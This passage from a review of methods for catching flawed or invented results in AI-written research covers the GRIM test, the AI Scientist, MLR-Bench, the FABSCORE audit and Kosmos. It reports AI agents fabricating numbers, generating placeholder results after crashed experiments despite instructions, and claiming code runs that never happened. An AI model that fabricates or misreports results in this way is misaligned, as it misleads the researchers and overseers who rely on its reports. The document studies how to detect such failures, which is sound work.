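A simpler test, called GRIM (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means"), needs only a mean and the number of people. Suppose 20 people rate their mood in whole numbers from 1 to 7, and a paper gives the mean as 3.47. The ratings must add up to a whole number. A total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50, so 20 ratings can't have a mean of 3.47.

With *n* people, the possible means are 1/*n* apart. For 20 people, only 20 of the 100 two-decimal values between 3.00 and 3.99 are possible, so GRIM would catch about 80% of means made up at random. It would catch about half for 50 people and none for 100 or more. The test also loses power if each person's score is an average of several answers. If 20 people each answer five questions, they give 100 answers, and every two-decimal mean is possible.

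A failed test does not prove that anyone invented data. If one of the 20 people skipped the question, the other 19 answers could add up to 66, which gives a mean of 3.47. The mean would then be right, and the paper's only mistake would be not mentioning the missing answer. *Tools of the data detective*, a review of such methods, says that an impossible mean is probably due to carelessness and only rarely to dishonesty.

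GRIM tests only whether a mean is possible, so a mean of 3.45 for 20 people will pass even if a model invented it. A checker needs the data or the code to find out whether anyone obtained that mean.

### The first papers written by AI

In 2024 the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI released the AI Scientist, a system that proposes research ideas, runs experiments and writes papers about them. In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist*, Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) tested the system with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They gave it a small program that recommends films and asked it for ways to make such programs use less energy.

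Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors. The system wrote papers about the other seven, and four of those contained wrong or invented numbers. Comparing the papers with the experiments' output should expose most such errors, but some of the other faults were in the experiments themselves. In one, the system planned to test four settings of a method but left the setting at 2 throughout. It also failed to rerun the standard method for comparison. The new method then appeared to give better results, although by design it could only save energy.

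The AI Scientist can also review papers. It recommended rejecting all seven papers it had written, but Beel and colleagues found that its reviews missed the most serious problems, including the flawed results. They tested it on one dataset and one research topic, so the rates are only a rough guide, even for that version.

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had Claude Code, a programming agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, carry out experiments for ten machine learning projects. In eight of the ten, the agent reported results based on synthetic or placeholder data instead of real experiments. The paper bases its claim that agents produce fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of cases on these ten projects. The sample is small, and a model judge made the count, though people confirmed many similar cases in a separate analysis.

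Judging by the agent's logs, this seems to have happened because the agent often responded to a crashed experiment by writing code that generated plausible results and carrying on, even when instructed not to make up results. Human reviewers noticed some of these cases because the numbers looked wrong. In one paper, random sampling scored 0.65 when it should have scored about 0.5. The model judge found more, because it could read the code and logs.

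### Rerunning the code behind a paper

*FABSCORE*, the 2026 audit mentioned earlier, goes further by running the code. Chen and colleagues give a coding agent the paper and its files. The agent lists the numerical results and figure labels, compares the paper with the code and any saved logs, and runs experiments where it needs more evidence. It then marks each claim as verified, fabricated or unverifiable. "Fabricated" means that the evidence contradicts the claim, so it covers programming mistakes and wrong formulas as well as invented results.

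They applied it to 144 papers from four sources. Three of the sources, The AI Scientist, MLR-Agent and FARS, are automated research systems. The fourth, Agents4Science, was a 2025 conference for papers with AI as the main author, though people helped with many of them. Some of the percentages for contradicted claims are calculated from the other columns.

| Source | Claims | Confirmed | Undecided | Contradicted | Papers with a contradicted claim |
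|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist (2024) | 1,271 | 82.5% | 3.6% | 13.9% | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent (2025) | 530 | 41.7% | 7.4% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science, accepted | 2,438 | 19.8% | 68.5% | 11.7% | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science, rejected | 1,387 | 30.0% | 16.5% | 53.6% | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 1,352 | 97.9% | 1.7% | 0.4% | 10.0% |
| All | 6,978 | 50.0% | 28.8% | 21.2% | |

The checker contradicted a much smaller share of claims in accepted conference papers than in rejected ones, but it left more than two-thirds of the accepted papers' claims undecided because code was missing or the evidence was too weak. Among the claims it could decide, it contradicted 37% in accepted papers and 64% in rejected ones, so the gap is real but smaller than it first appears. A researcher who withholds code will also have fewer claims contradicted.

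FARS did far better than the older systems. Chen and colleagues suggest that it uses stronger models and divides work between agents more elaborately, though they don't know which models it uses. In one of its few errors, it reported an improvement of about 10 percentage points when its own results file gave 2.2. Simply comparing the paper with the file catches this kind of error. FARS's developers also recruited experts to review its papers, and audited the papers against the underlying files (*FARS*, 2026).

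For 1,174 of the 1,479 contradicted claims, the code did not carry out the experiment in the paper. About 177 claims conflicted mainly with a saved log, and about 21 with the result of a rerun. These counts somewhat understate the role of reruns, because a claim with several faults is counted only under the earliest one.

### False alarms and missed faults

Six researchers checked the contradicted claims in 30 of the papers, with two of them looking at each claim. They compared two versions of the checker, one using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the other using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with GPT-5.4.

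| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Claims contradicted | 144 | 337 |
| Confirmed by the researchers | 142 | 270 |
| False alarms | 2 (1.4%) | 67 (19.9%) |

Chen and colleagues chose Claude Code for the full audit because a false accusation of fabrication is serious. But Codex found almost twice as many real faults in the same papers. If the two agents divided the results into claims in the same way, Claude Code found at most 142 of 270 real faults, or 53%. The 21.2% in the full audit may therefore be well below the true rate. Nobody searched the papers for faults that both agents missed, so neither agent's recall is known.

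Even so, the audit caught much more than reviewers who saw only the text. The AI reviewers of the Agents4Science papers raised concerns about only 142 of the 1,027 claims that the checker contradicted in those papers. When they noticed a problem, it was usually because the paper contradicted itself.

Newer models haven't removed the need for such checks. In the benchmark behind the misattribution study, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, met 97.8% of the integrity criteria on average, according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues, but the six agents that never passed the integrity gate met only 54% to 67%. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) tests the writing step separately by having a model reconstruct a paper from an overview of the research. People examined 97 major contradictions the evaluation had found in papers by GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and judged 96% genuine. With a longer overview,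 Sonnet 4.6's average score for invented content fell from 9.8 to 2.3, which suggests that models often make things up to fill gaps in what they're given.

A model's answer may also report a calculation that was never run. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched models' answers for statements that a computer had run a program and returned a result. It flagged 26 answers, and two experts confirmed that ten of them described runs that had never happened. The search looked only for certain wording, so it doesn't show how common such false reports are. They are another reason for a checker to accept only logs that the software itself recorded.

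### Correct data, wrong conclusions

The best evidence on conclusions comes from Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific that analyses a dataset, searches the literature and writes reports. It links every statement to the code or publication behind it. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to judge each one "supported" or "refuted" without seeing the code or publications that Kosmos had cited. If the scientists were unsure because a statement was unclear, the team clarified it and asked for a definite answer.

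The method depended on the type of statement. The counts below are the ones that fit the published percentages, and the ranges are approximate 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of statement | What the scientist did | Accurate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | Analysed the same data independently in Python | 47 of 55 (85.5%) | 74% to 92% |
| Literature | Searched for supporting research | 23 of 28 (82.1%) | 64% to 92% |
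| Synthesis | Judged whether the interpretation was reasonable | 11 of 19 (57.9%) | 36% to 77% |
| All | | 81 of 102 (79.4%) | 71% to 86% |

The score for data analysis isn't directly comparable with the match rates of a recomputation program, because the scientists' results only had to support the main idea, not agree exactly with the printed numbers. But a new analysis can expose mistakes that a rerun would repeat. For example, Kosmos reported a very strong correlation between two substances in mouse brains. The scientist who checked this found only a weak correlation that was not significant, and concluded that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice.

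Synthesis statements made up 19% of the sample but 8 of the 21 errors. Data analysis statements accounted for another 8 and literature statements for 5. Even a perfect check of the data analysis would have left 13 errors. Software could help check the literature statements by finding the cited passages, but the synthesis statements required judgement about what the results meant. Mitchener and colleagues think Kosmos often treated statistically significant results as scientifically important. The evaluators also noticed that it tended to overstate its claims.

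The scientists who judged the synthesis statements were told to assume that the findings behind them were correct, but a conclusion is sound only if both the finding and its interpretation are right. If each conclusion depended on one data analysis statement and the errors were independent, about 49% of conclusions (0.855 × 0.579) would be right on both counts. The sample is too small for a precise estimate, and all three reports came from a system presented by its own developers, but the difference in accuracy between calculation and interpretation is large enough to take seriously.

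The links help a reader investigate a statement but don't make checking quick. A Kosmos report has three or four sections with about 25 claims each. At the overall accuracy of 79.4%, between 15 and 21 claims would be wrong, and a reader wouldn't know which ones.

### What journals and conferences check

Most journals and conferences do not rerun the code behind a paper. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification by Journals is Possible* (2026) finds that most of their policies consist of statements or checklists about reproducibility, which don't guarantee that an independent group has run the experiments. Some conferences have committees that test the submitted code, and some hold challenges in which other researchers try to reproduce published results.

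Adding a language model to such a review doesn't automatically improve it. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (2026) describes an experiment in which 288 researchers, randomly assigned to 103 teams, tried to reproduce social science findings and looked for errors. Some teams worked without AI, some used ChatGPT as an assistant, and some left most of the work to it. The teams with an assistant did better than those led by ChatGPT, but no better than those without AI. The manuscript dates from March 2026, so the experiment used older models than those now available. Coding agents that can run a whole project may give different results.

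The *FABSCORE* audit suggests that journals could, at little cost, reject submissions with incomplete code before anyone tries to rerun them. Systems such as data-to-paper, which link each figure to the code that produced it, would make this easier. Having someone run the code for every paper would cost more, and the benefit is harder to predict. Caquelin, Heyard and colleagues describe a randomised trial of that approach in *Testing Computational Reproducibility Review in Editorial Workflows of Academic Journals*. The trial tests whether results are easier to reproduce when papers receive a reproducibility review before publication than when they go through ordinary peer review alone.
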